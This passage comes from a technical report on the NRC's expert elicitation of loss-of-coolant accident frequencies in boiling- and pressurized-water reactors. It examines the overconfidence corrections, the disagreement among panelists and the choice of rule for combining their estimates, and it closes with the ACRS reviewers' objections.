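Targeted 3 passed the test, but NRC still saw problems with it. The choice of whom to correct was somewhat arbitrary, and the method corrected each selected panelist the same way at every break size, although people probably become more overconfident as they extrapolate further from the data. NRC also describes the dividing line inconsistently, once as three bands of panelists separated at error factors of 10 and 50, and once as a single cutoff of 20 for Category 6. Brothers called the targeted method "too serendipitous" because it seemed to fit existing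 data instead of following a rule. If an analyst picks a correction because its results resemble earlier estimates, agreement with those estimates is no longer evidence that the results are right.

### The correction NRC adopted

The final scheme adjusts each panelist's total frequencies instead of their individual answers. For each reactor type, category and date, NRC took the geometric mean of all the panelists' error factors, raised any smaller error factor to that level, and left larger ones unchanged. It did this separately for the upper and lower halves of the distribution, then recalculated the means.

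Consider an invented panelist whose Category 5 estimate for PWRs has a median of 1 × 10⁻⁸, a 5th percentile of 1 × 10⁻⁹ and a 95th percentile of 8 × 10⁻⁸. His lower and upper error factors are 10 and 8. The panel's actual geometric means for this category were 20 and 26, so both of his go up:

| | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
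| Corrected | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The correction triples his mean. It in effect treats his original bounds as the 10th and 85th percentiles, so his 90 percent interval counts as a 75 percent interval. It would change nothing for a colleague with the same median and error factors of 100.

Because only the narrower panelists move, the effect on the group estimates is modest. These are the factors by which Targeted 3 and the adopted scheme raised the group estimates for PWRs at 25 years:

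| LOCA category | Targeted 3, mean | Targeted 3, 95th percentile | Adopted, mean | Adopted, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

For BWRs, Targeted 3 raised the means by factors of 1.9 to 2.9, and the adopted scheme raised them by factors of 1.2 to 1.9. NRC preferred the adopted scheme because nobody had to choose which panelists to correct or by how much, and because its correction generally grew with break size. NRC used the corrected figures as its summary estimates and kept the uncorrected ones as its baseline.

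### Should analysts correct an expert's ranges?

Brothers doubted that any correction was appropriate. The research on overconfidence is inconsistent, and some of it suggests that asking for ratios instead of probabilities reduces the problem. An interviewer can also help by asking probing questions, such as how a specific value outside the expert's range could occur. Some authors claim that people who know both their subject and how to estimate probabilities are not overconfident.

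Another objection applies specifically to the adopted scheme, which widens a narrow range in the same way whether the range reflects real knowledge or carelessness.

The panel's results weaken some of these points. In the training exercise, ranges for ratios still contained the truth only about 71 percent of the time. To justify combining the panelists' answers, NRC itself argued that the questions went so far beyond their direct expertise that they resembled almanac questions put to an arbitrary group of people. If that comparison is sound, the overconfidence seen in the exercise should also apply to their answers about pipes.

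On that view, the adopted correction is too weak because it compares panelists only with one another. If all their ranges were too narrow by the same factor, the scheme would correct them no more than if the ranges were right. The typical upper error factor for a Category 3 break in a PWR was 13, and the scheme does not adjust a panelist who gave that value. If his range were as unreliable as those in the exercise, which contained the true value 69 percent of the time, his error factor should be about 64 and his mean about six times higher.

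## How far the experts disagreed

After widening the narrowest ranges, NRC combined the panelists' totals into one set of estimates for each reactor type. It averaged their logarithms, and other averaging rules would have raised some of the means more than tenfold. These are the summary estimates at 25 years of operation, per reactor-year:

| Reactor type | LOCA category | Break larger than | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
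|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 1 | ½ inch | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |
| BWR | 2 | 1⅞ inches | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BWR | 3 | 3¼ inches | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BWR | 4 | 7 inches | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| BWR | 5 | 18 inches | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
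| BWR | 6 | 41 inches | 6.3 × 10⁻¹² | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| PWR | 1 | ½ inch | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻² |
| PWR | 2 | 1⅝ inches | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| PWR | 3 | 3 inches | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PWR | 4 | 7 inches | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PWR | 5 | 14 inches | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
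| PWR | 6 | 31 inches | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

For PWRs, the median frequency falls from 3.9 in 1,000 per year in Category 1 to about 1 in a billion in Category 6, a factor of more than three million. The mean falls by a factor of only 250,000, because the panelists were less sure about larger breaks and greater uncertainty raises the mean. At the mean frequency for Category 5, a fleet of a hundred PWRs would have a break larger than 14 inches about once in 50,000 years.

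Category 1 breaks are roughly ten times as frequent in PWRs as in BWRs because PWRs have steam generator tubes. Panelists were still concerned about IGSCC in BWR recirculation pipes, so the BWR mean in Category 5 is about seven times the PWR mean, even though the BWR threshold is 18 inches instead of 14. The BWR median drops a thousandfold from Category 5 to Category 6, which only a reactor vessel failure can cause.

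The panel estimated frequencies only at these six sizes. An analyst who wants the frequency of breaks larger than 10 inches has to interpolate, and the most cautious choice is to use the figure for 7 inches.

### Changes by 40 and 60 years

The panelists expected little change over the following 15 years. By 40 years, the PWR mean for Category 1 falls by about 30 percent, because the panelists expected better maintenance of steam generator tubes and control rod nozzles. The other PWR means rise by factors of 1.2 to 2.6. The BWR means for Categories 1 to 5 change by 40 percent or less, and the Category 6 mean rises by about 60 percent as radiation makes the vessel more brittle. The NRC considered these differences small enough to recommend the 25-year figures for the whole period.

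The changes by 60 years are larger, especially for PWRs. Before the correction for overconfidence, the PWR means rise eightfold in Category 3, tenfold in Categories 4 and 5, and eighteenfold in Category 6. The BWR means rise less than threefold in Categories 1 to 5 and less than tenfold in Category 6.

Nearly all the panelists expected plants and regulators to control the existing forms of cracking, so most of these increases are not forecasts that known problems will get worse. The panelists were unsure how well the remedies for PWSCC would work in the long run, and many expected new forms of damage to appear from time to time, although none could name one. Some used the history of IGSCC and flow-accelerated corrosion to judge how serious a new form might be and how long plants would take to control it.

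### Uncertainty and disagreement

Error factors measure how unsure each expert is, whereas panel diversity is the spread between the experts' estimates. Two experts who both gave a median of one in a million and an error factor of 100 would agree completely, though each would be very unsure. If their medians were a thousand times apart and each gave an error factor of 2, they would both be confident but disagree completely.

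In this study, both kinds of spread were generally larger for larger breaks. The next table shows the geometric mean of the panel's upper error factors before correction. It also shows a measure of diversity, which is the top of the 95 percent confidence interval for the group's median divided by the bottom.

| LOCA category | BWR error factor | BWR interval, top ÷ bottom | PWR error factor | PWR interval, top ÷ bottom |
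|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 11 | 40 |
| 3 | 9 | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| 4 | 10 | 46 | 13 | 30 |
| 5 | 14 | 17 | 26 | 400 |
| 6 | 29 | 760 | 33 | 1,300 |

The typical expert's uncertainty grows fairly steadily from one category to the next, but the disagreement among experts grows in jumps. For PWRs, the disagreement increases sharply between Categories 1 and 2, changes little up to Category 4 and then increases sharply again.

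The typical error factor also hides large differences between panelists, whom the NRC identifies only by letter when it reports their estimates. For Category 1 breaks in PWRs, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th ranged from less than 10 for Panelists A, B and L to 100 for Panelist H. For Category 6, the ratio was about 100 for A, B, H and L, and more than 10,000 for C, E and J. Panelist H was therefore about as sure of the frequency of the largest breaks as of the smallest, although only the smallest had ever occurred.

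NRC calculated the 95 percent confidence interval for the group's median by treating the panelists as a sample from a larger population of experts. The interval therefore indicates where the typical expert's median probably lies. It does not have a 95 percent chance of containing the true break frequency. If most experts in the field made the same mistake, their estimates could cluster tightly around the wrong value.

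The number of respondents also affects the two measures of disagreement in opposite ways. The group estimates combine eight totals for BWRs and nine for PWRs. A larger panel would probably have had a wider gap between its highest and lowest estimates, because each new member might give an extreme answer. But its confidence interval would have been narrower, because the interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of respondents. With 36 experts who disagreed just as much, the interval for Category 6 breaks in PWRs would span a factor of about 23 instead of 1,300.

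### The highest and lowest estimates

For Category 1 breaks in BWRs, the highest median, from Panelist C, was about 30 times the lowest, from Panelist G. The same two panelists' medians differed by a factor of 600 in Category 3 and more than 1,700 in Category 4.

For PWRs, the panelists' highest and lowest medians differed by only a factor of 8 in Category 1. They differed by three to four orders of magnitude in Categories 2 to 4, about five in Category 5 and about seven in Category 6, where Panelist A's median was the highest and Panelist J's the lowest.

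The Category 6 medians for A and J can be estimated from the simple average of the nine medians, which was 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A's median was so much larger than the others that it must account for most of that average. That puts A's median at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly one in a million per year, and J's at about 1 × 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion.

J's 95th percentile was below every other panelist's 5th percentile, so J's range did not overlap with anyone else's. Each range was supposed to have a 90 percent chance of containing the true frequency, but if J's range contains it, the other eight all miss it. A's median was above the other panelists' 95th percentiles. These gaps are evidence of overconfidence about reactor breaks. The training exercise could not provide such evidence because it was about men's health.

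Because the panel was small, one or two people account for much of the measured range. The Category 6 medians span a factor of about ten million. Leaving out panelist J reduces that to 4,000, and leaving out A as well reduces it to 100. That is fairly close agreement among the other seven about an event nobody had ever seen, but it may be partly due to the base cases they shared. An extreme answer is not necessarily wrong, and NRC kept both J and A in the group estimates.

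The experts' 5th and 95th percentiles varied more for PWRs than for BWRs, partly because Expert J gave a total for PWRs but not for BWRs. Without J, the spreads are similar for the two reactor types.

For Categories 5 and 6, the panelists disagreed less about how high the frequency might be (their 95th percentiles) than about their medians. Agreement on the upper end is more useful to a regulator, who would worry more about underestimating the frequency than overestimating it.

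### Agreement on pipes and mechanisms

The panelists' reasoning varied much less than their numbers. Most thought a small pipe was more likely to break completely than a large pipe was to open by the same amount. A crack of a given length is a greater threat to a small pipe, and plants inspect small pipes less thoroughly, if at all. Many small pipes also have socket welds, in which one pipe fits inside a collar, and these tend to crack from vibration. The main source of breaks in each category should therefore be the smallest pipe or component that can leak fast enough. The panel identified these as the leading sources:

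| LOCA category | BWR | PWR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small instrument and drain lines, control rod penetrations | Steam generator tubes, control rod nozzles, pressurizer heater sleeves |
| 2 | Small instrument and drain lines, control rod penetrations | Control rod nozzles, small instrument and drain lines |
| 3 | Recirculation pipes | Several auxiliary pipes, surge line, nozzles and component bodies |
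| 4 | Recirculation pipes | Surge line, hot leg, several auxiliary pipes, nozzles and component bodies |
| 5 | Recirculation and residual heat removal pipes | Hot leg, surge line, residual heat removal pipes, manways and component bodies |
| 6 | Reactor vessel | Hot leg, component bodies |

BWR recirculation pipes are an exception to the rule about small pipes. Most panelists ranked them first for Category 3 and 4 breaks, even though several other BWR pipes that could cause such breaks are smaller. They did so because some plants still had the original steel, with cracks that had started before the water chemistry improved.

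In PWRs, components other than pipes contribute 32 times as much as pipes to the mean frequency of Category 1 breaks, and almost seven times as much in Category 2. In higher categories, the two contributions differ by no more than a factor of three. In BWRs, pipes contribute more in every category except the last.

The panelists also broadly agreed on the causes. Nearly everyone expected breaks to start at welds, which have high residual stresses and most of the manufacturing defects. For PWRs, most panelists named PWSCC, thermal fatigue and vibration. PWSCC progresses faster at higher temperatures, so they were more concerned about the hot leg and surge line than about the cooler pipes that return water to the vessel. For BWRs, they named IGSCC, thermal fatigue, vibration and flow-accelerated corrosion, although only one panelist still thought flow-accelerated corrosion was a serious LOCA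 threat. Many panelists worried about thermal fatigue because it can produce a family of cracks over a wide area, and because it attacks many materials, which makes it hard to decide where to inspect.

Many panelists expected aging to matter most in pipes 6 to 14 inches across. Plants have many of these pipes, and operators inspect them less rigorously than the largest pipes and cannot replace them as easily as the smallest. A transition break size within that range would put some of these pipes under the less strict rules.

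The panel reached no clear consensus on which PWR systems mattered most in Categories 3 and 4, or on how the largest PWR components other than pipes would fail. NRC attributes the wide spread of estimates for PWR Categories 2 to 4 partly to disagreement about the contributing factors. For Categories 5 and 6, it reports no significant disagreement about these factors and attributes the spread to the difficulty of estimating rare events. That explanation fits the hot leg, but it fits the other large components less well, given the lack of consensus NRC reports on how they would fail.

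### Why similar reasoning led to different numbers

Some panelists compared systems by counting susceptible welds, which shows how often pipes break relative to each other but not how often any of them breaks. If the hot leg has seven welds prone to PWSCC and the surge line has one, the hot leg contributes seven times as much to the total break frequency. Two experts could agree on that ratio and still disagree by a factor of a million about how often one such weld breaks.

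The panelists' estimates were close where service data could establish the frequency. Almost all the panelists expected steam generator tube ruptures to dominate Category 1 breaks in PWRs, and they had past ruptures to count. Tubes are too small to contribute much to Category 2, and the ratio of the highest median to the lowest rises from 8 in Category 1 to at least 1,000 in Category 2. The good agreement in Category 1 is therefore mostly about tubes, and is little evidence of how well the panelists could estimate pipe breaks.

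Without such data, the starting point mattered greatly. Most panelists started from operating experience, but several relied mainly on fracture models and checked them in some way against the failure record. The group's Category 6 median for PWRs, 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, is almost the same as Lydell's figure for the hot leg, 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. J's median is about 13,000 times lower than Lydell's figure but about a hundred times higher than Harris's. Reaching it from the service record would have required an enormous reduction, so J more likely started from a fracture model, though the numbers alone are not proof. A's estimate is about 900 times Lydell's figure, which was itself the highest that any of the four analysts gave for the hot leg, so the choice of base case does not explain it.

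Panelists also disagreed about how likely a small failure is to become a large one. C thought that IGSCC in a recirculation pipe was nearly as likely to cause a Category 4 break as a Category 1 break, because a pipe that failed would go straight to a large opening. The rest of the panel agreed that IGSCC mattered but did not share this view. In the group estimates, the BWR median falls by a factor of about 140 between those two categories. The gap between C and G was a factor of 30 in Category 1 and grew by a further factor of almost 60 by Category 4. Slightly more than half of their disagreement at Category 4, measured on a logarithmic scale, is therefore about how quickly the frequency falls with break size.

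Operating experience could do little to correct either of them. The simple average of the eight BWR medians implies that C's Category 4 estimate was about 4 in 10,000 per year. Even at that frequency, there was about a 75 percent chance of seeing no such break in the 710 reactor-years covered by the 1999 study.

Different views of PWSCC probably also contributed to the disagreement. NRC attributes the larger upper error factors for PWRs to uncertainty about its effects, and Harris's calculated result for the hot leg rose by many orders of magnitude when he included it. An expert who thought plants would soon control PWSCC could reasonably give a much lower frequency than one who expected it to spread first. Experts could reasonably differ by a similar amount over unknown mechanisms, especially at 60 years, because they had no data on how often such mechanisms appear or how much damage they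 do.

Whether panelists reasoned top-down or bottom-up is a less convincing explanation for the largest gaps. In the sets of answers that NRC used for its simulations, panelists added up between 2 and 14 contributions. Adding 14 equal contributions instead of 2 raises the total only sevenfold, so the number of contributions cannot by itself make estimates differ by a factor of thousands. The method could still matter indirectly if it led panelists to choose different base cases or leave out an important component.

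Panelists' attitudes toward US plants may also have influenced their estimates. Those with the most international experience tended to rate US safety culture lower than the others did, and some thought US plants often chose the quickest fix without finding the root cause. NRC asked separately only about future changes in safety culture, so any view of its current quality went into the frequency estimates themselves. Some panelists thought a very poor culture could raise one plant's LOCA frequency by a factor of 10 to 100. A milder disagreement about the whole fleet would presumably have a smaller effect, far too small to explain the gap between A and J.

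In his review of the draft, Brothers also suggested that the panelists' expertise may not have been equally relevant to every estimate, so some outliers might come from people answering questions on subjects they knew less well. He thought more group discussion might have made the answers more consistent, but recognized that a few forceful members could then have swayed the rest. Discussion would probably help most with a specific technical claim, such as C's view that a cracked recirculation pipe would go straight to a large break, which other specialists could challenge with crack measurements and fracture calculations. They would have much less evidence to use in a dispute over whether an unknown mechanism makes the largest breaks ten times or a thousand times more likely.

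## Combining the experts into a group estimate

Eight panelists estimated total frequencies for BWRs and nine did so for PWRs, but a risk analyst usually needs one estimate for each break size. The NRC found that the rule for combining the panelists' estimates affected the results more than any other choice it tested. For BWR breaks larger than 7 inches, two rules applied to the same answers give means of about 7 and about 260 breaks per million reactor-years.

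### Three rules and what they measure

Suppose that *n* experts give the values u₁, u₂, … uₙ for the same quantity, such as the median frequency of Category 5 breaks. The three rules are:

- Geometric-mean aggregation: (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n), which is the same as averaging the logarithms
- Arithmetic-mean aggregation: (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n
- Mixture aggregation: G(x) = [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + Fₙ(x)] / n, where Fᵢ(x) is the probability that expert *i* gives to the frequency being below x

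The first two rules combine the experts' estimates one statistic at a time, so the group's 95th percentile, for example, depends only on the experts' 95th percentiles. Mixture aggregation combines the experts' whole distributions, and the analyst then reads the median, mean and percentiles from the combined distribution.

The geometric mean gives the middle of the experts' estimates when the analyst measures disagreement as ratios, and the arithmetic mean gives their ordinary average. The mixture gives the probability that the frequency is below x for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. Its mean always equals the arithmetic average of the experts' means, but its percentiles can differ from the arithmetic averages of their percentiles.

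Take three invented experts who put the frequency of a break at 1 in a billion, 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000 per year:

- geometric mean = (10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁵)^(1/3) = 4.6 × 10⁻⁸
- arithmetic mean = (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵) / 3 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁶

The arithmetic mean is about 70 times higher than the geometric mean, and 99.9 percent of it comes from the third expert's estimate. If the first expert lowered his estimate a thousandfold, to 1 in a trillion, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall tenfold. An estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts estimated.

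Now suppose that the three figures are medians and that each expert has an error factor of 10. The rules give these group estimates:

| Rule | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mixture | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

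The geometric-mean range is exactly as wide as one expert's range, although the experts' medians differ by a factor of 10,000. An analyst who saw only that row would not know the experts had disagreed, so NRC reported separate confidence intervals to show this. The arithmetic-mean row describes the group's beliefs poorly because its 5th percentile is above the 95th percentiles of two of the three experts. Only the mixture keeps both the experts' uncertainty and their disagreement in a single distribution.

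The mixture and the arithmetic mean give the same mean, and either can give the higher 95th percentile, so NRC is not quite right that the mixture always gives a higher mean and 95th percentile than the other rules. If the third expert's error factor were 100, the 95th percentile would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the mixture and 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the arithmetic mean.

### How much the rule changed the estimates

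The next table gives the arithmetic average of the panelists' mean frequencies at 25 years, corrected for overconfidence. The ratios compare this average with the geometric-mean result, first with the correction and then without it. The mixture has the same mean as the arithmetic average, so the ratios also apply to the mixture.

| LOCA category | BWR mean | Ratio | Ratio, uncorrected | PWR mean | Ratio | Ratio, uncorrected |
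|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 | 14 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 36 | 41 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 | 11 |
| 6 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.9 | 8.6 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 52 | 26 |

Each large ratio is due to one or two panelists. In BWR Categories 3 and 4, the cause is Panelist C, who thought a cracked recirculation pipe would go straight to a large break. In PWR Categories 5 and 6, the causes are Panelist A, whose medians were far above the others', and Panelist C. C's medians for the largest PWR breaks were close to the rest of the group's, but he was so unsure of them that his means were among the highest.

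An unsure expert can therefore dominate an average of means even if he agrees with the others about the median. If two experts give the same median but error factors of 10 and 1,000, NRC's method makes the second expert's mean about 500 times the first's, so nearly all of the average comes from him. This is reasonable if he knows of a real way the frequency could be very high, but much less reasonable if his range is wide only because he has no idea what the frequency is.

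NRC says the correction for overconfidence slightly reduces the ratios because it makes the panelists' estimates less diverse. That is true of most categories, but the ratio doubles for the largest PWR breaks, probably because panelist A gave the highest median with a fairly narrow range. The correction widened that range, which raised A's mean and therefore the arithmetic average.

In July 2004 the Commission told its staff that the new design-basis break could be the size with a mean frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. The largest ratio is not the most important for regulation, because even the higher estimate for PWR Category 6 is well below that frequency. For BWRs, drawing straight lines between the estimates on logarithmic scales gives a break size of about 6 inches at that frequency with the geometric mean and between 15 and 16 inches with the arithmetic mean. The corresponding sizes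 for PWRs are about 3½ inches and just under 7 inches.

The choice of mean can change the direction of a forecast. Between 25 and 40 years of operation, the geometric-mean estimate for BWR Category 4 rises from 7.3 to 9.4 per million reactor-years, while the arithmetic-mean estimate falls from 260 to 140, presumably because C expected plants to control stress corrosion cracking better.

NRC also tried the median of the panelists' estimates and a trimmed geometric mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Both were usually within a factor of two of the ordinary geometric mean. The exception was BWR Category 6, where two panelists gave means about a hundred times lower than the rest, and the median was about five times the geometric mean.

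The trimmed mean is a weak test of whether Panelist J's very low estimates for large PWR breaks pulled the group estimate down, because trimming also removes Panelist A's high estimates, and the two effects largely cancel. NRC had worried about J's influence and took the small differences that trimming made as evidence that J's estimates did not lower the group's. For the Category 6 medians, leaving out both panelists raises the geometric mean by about 40 percent, but leaving out J alone roughly triples it.

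With the geometric mean, the group estimate also depends on whether the analyst adds the frequencies for different components before or after combining the experts. Suppose one expert expects 1 pipe break and 100 other breaks per million years, and a second expects the reverse. Each expert's total is 101, so the geometric mean of the totals is 101. If the analyst combines the experts separately for each category, the geometric mean is 10 for pipes and 10 for other components, for a total of 20. The arithmetic mean gives 101 either way. NRC combined the totals, and found that combining pipes and other components separately usually changed the results by less than a factor of two. Combining the totals gave slightly higher figures, as it must when the same experts contribute to both calculations.

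### The argument for the geometric mean

The NRC assumed that each panelist's estimate equals the true value multiplied by a personal error factor. If the errors are independent, and the panelists as a group are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, averaging the logarithms of the estimates lets the errors cancel. The geometric mean is then a natural estimate of the true value.

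Treating the errors as multiplicative suits answers that span many orders of magnitude. The assumption that the errors are balanced has much less support, because nobody knows the true frequency of large breaks. The errors are also not fully independent, since many panelists started from the same few base cases. If a base case was a hundred times too low, averaging the estimates built on it would not fix the error.

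NRC also argued that a group estimate should fall near the middle of the panel. A figure that comes almost entirely from one expert is hard to describe as the view of nine, which is a good reason not to present the arithmetic mean as a consensus. But the middle of a panel can be far from the truth, so this argument is not evidence about how often pipes break.

Earlier studies had combined expert estimates in different ways. NRC had used the median in several studies of rupture probabilities when experts differed by orders of magnitude. It also cited Meyer and Booker's handbook on expert judgment, which recommends the median or geometric mean when extreme values are a concern. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards generally recommend averaging probabilities, but for very low ones they prefer to average the logarithms of the odds. For a tiny probability *p*, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) are almost equal to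 *p*, so this amounts to taking the geometric mean. NUREG-1150, however, had averaged the experts' probability distributions.

NRC also argued that the geometric-mean results agreed with operating experience and earlier estimates. For Category 1, the geometric means are closer to the record than the arithmetic means. BWRs had about 5.5 such events per 10,000 reactor-years through 2006, compared with estimates of 6.5 for the geometric mean and 14 for the arithmetic mean. But the two means differ little for the smallest breaks. They differ most for BWR Category 4, where even the arithmetic mean implies only 0.18 breaks in the 710 reactor-years used in the 1999 study, so a record with no breaks is consistent with either estimate.

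Agreement with earlier studies weakly favors the geometric mean. For BWR Category 4, the geometric mean is about a third of the 1999 estimate for large breaks, while the arithmetic mean is 11 times that estimate and nearly as high as the pipeline-based figure in WASH-1400. This evidence is weak because many panelists had used the same service data as the 1999 study, so their typical answer was likely to resemble its results.

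### The argument for averaging the distributions

The argument for the mixture is that a regulator who cannot tell which expert is right, and gives each an equal chance, should average their means, because the chance of a break in the coming year is very nearly the mean frequency. If a break would do $10 billion of harm, the three invented experts' estimates give an expected loss of about $33,000 per plant per year with the arithmetic mean and $460 with the geometric mean. A safety measure costing $5,000 a year could therefore look worthwhile with the arithmetic mean but not with the geometric mean.

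The geometric mean can also be far from the correct frequency when only one expert is right. In the invented case, if the third expert has the correct frequency, the geometric mean is too low by a factor of more than 200 and the arithmetic mean by a factor of 3. If the first expert is right, the geometric mean is too high by a factor of 46 and the arithmetic mean by a factor of about 3,300.

Whether the first pair of errors is worse than the second depends on how the user measures them. The geometric mean keeps errors small when they are measured as ratios, while the arithmetic mean keeps them small when they are measured in numbers of breaks. Over a million reactor-years, a user who misses the third expert's warning when it is right fails to expect 10 breaks, while a user who gives it a one-third chance when it is wrong expects 3 that never happen. A regulator concerned with harm has good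 reason to care about the number of breaks, although very high estimates can also lead to spending that would do more for safety elsewhere.

The weakest premise in this argument is that each expert has an equal chance of being right. The estimates are more like nine poor measurements of the same quantity than nine rival theories, one of which must be true, so several that cluster together should count against one that does not. The other seven BWR panelists rejected C's claim about recirculation pipes, so on this view it should get a weight below one in eight. But the weight would have to be much lower to make C's estimate unimportant. Even at 1 in 80, his Category 4 median of about 4 in 10,000 would add 5 in a million to the average.

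Even if the panelists are treated as measurements, using the geometric mean as an expected frequency is not fully justified, because the center of the measurements is uncertain. For the largest PWR breaks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the group's median spans a factor of 1,300. If a lognormal distribution describes that uncertainty, its mean is about five times the geometric mean. Full averaging would produce a much larger increase, since the arithmetic mean of the panelists' medians is about 125 times the geometric mean.

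NRC staff also objected that the mixture assumes the panel is a random sample of all experts, which it was not (Shukla, 2008, *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee*). This is a fair warning against claiming to know the views of the whole profession. But the staff's own confidence intervals also rely on treating the panelists as a sample from a larger population, so the objection applies to both methods. A regulator can also use a mixture to represent doubt about which of these panelists to believe, without assuming anything about other experts.

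Research on combining forecasts partly supports each side. Averaging the distributions of experts who judge their own uncertainty correctly gives a group distribution that is too wide. Averaging percentiles avoids this, but tends to leave the group overconfident if the experts are. Overconfidence looks like the more serious problem for this panel, because A's and J's estimates for the largest PWR breaks were so far from everyone else's ranges.

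### Weighting experts by their performance

The NRC gave every panelist equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, usually called the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions. The questions come from the experts' field, and the analyst knows the answers but the experts do not.

Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every question. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the true values 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time if the expert is well calibrated. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The analyst weights each expert by the product of this score and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and can exclude anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. The group distribution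 is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

Overconfidence sharply lowers an expert's calibration score. With 20 questions, an expert whose true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 in the four bins matches the ideal and scores 1. An expert with 4, 6, 6 and 4 has ranges that contain the true value only 60 percent of the time, and scores about 0.006. The second expert would have almost no influence on the group estimate, even if his ranges were several times as informative as the first expert's.

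Comparisons across many elicitations have generally found that performance weights beat equal weights, even on test questions that were not used to set the weights, although critics have disputed the size of the advantage. The LOCA panel's practice questions could not have supplied useful weights, because they were about men's health. NRC could instead have asked the panelists how many cracks or leaks of a given kind plants found in some period, and checked the answers against records they had not seen.

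Performance weights probably would not have settled the largest disagreements. The panelists largely agreed about the smallest PWR breaks, and A and J disagreed mainly about breaks that had never happened. Both might have done equally well on questions about leaks. Performance weights are based only on the skills tested, and no test was available for extrapolating from a leak to the complete failure of a hot leg.

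### The reviewers' objections

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of specialists who advise the Commission, reviewed a draft in November and December 2004. Its letter, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2004), recommended that the staff revise the report before releasing it for public comment.

The committee objected mainly that the staff had averaged the experts' percentiles instead of their distributions, contrary to NUREG-1150 and major studies of earthquake hazards. It wanted one composite distribution to represent what the expert community knew. Risk models need a distribution for the frequency of each accident, and a confidence interval around each percentile does not supply one. The draft also did not recommend any of its results, and the committee said this placed "an extraordinary burden" on users who knew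 little about combining expert opinions.

The committee also objected that it could not tell how much the panelists had allowed for differences between plants. It had learned that some panelists doubled the flow to count both ends of a severed pipe while others did not, and it asked the staff to make the results consistent. Doubling the flow has the same effect as making the hole about 40 percent wider, which is enough to move some breaks into a different category.

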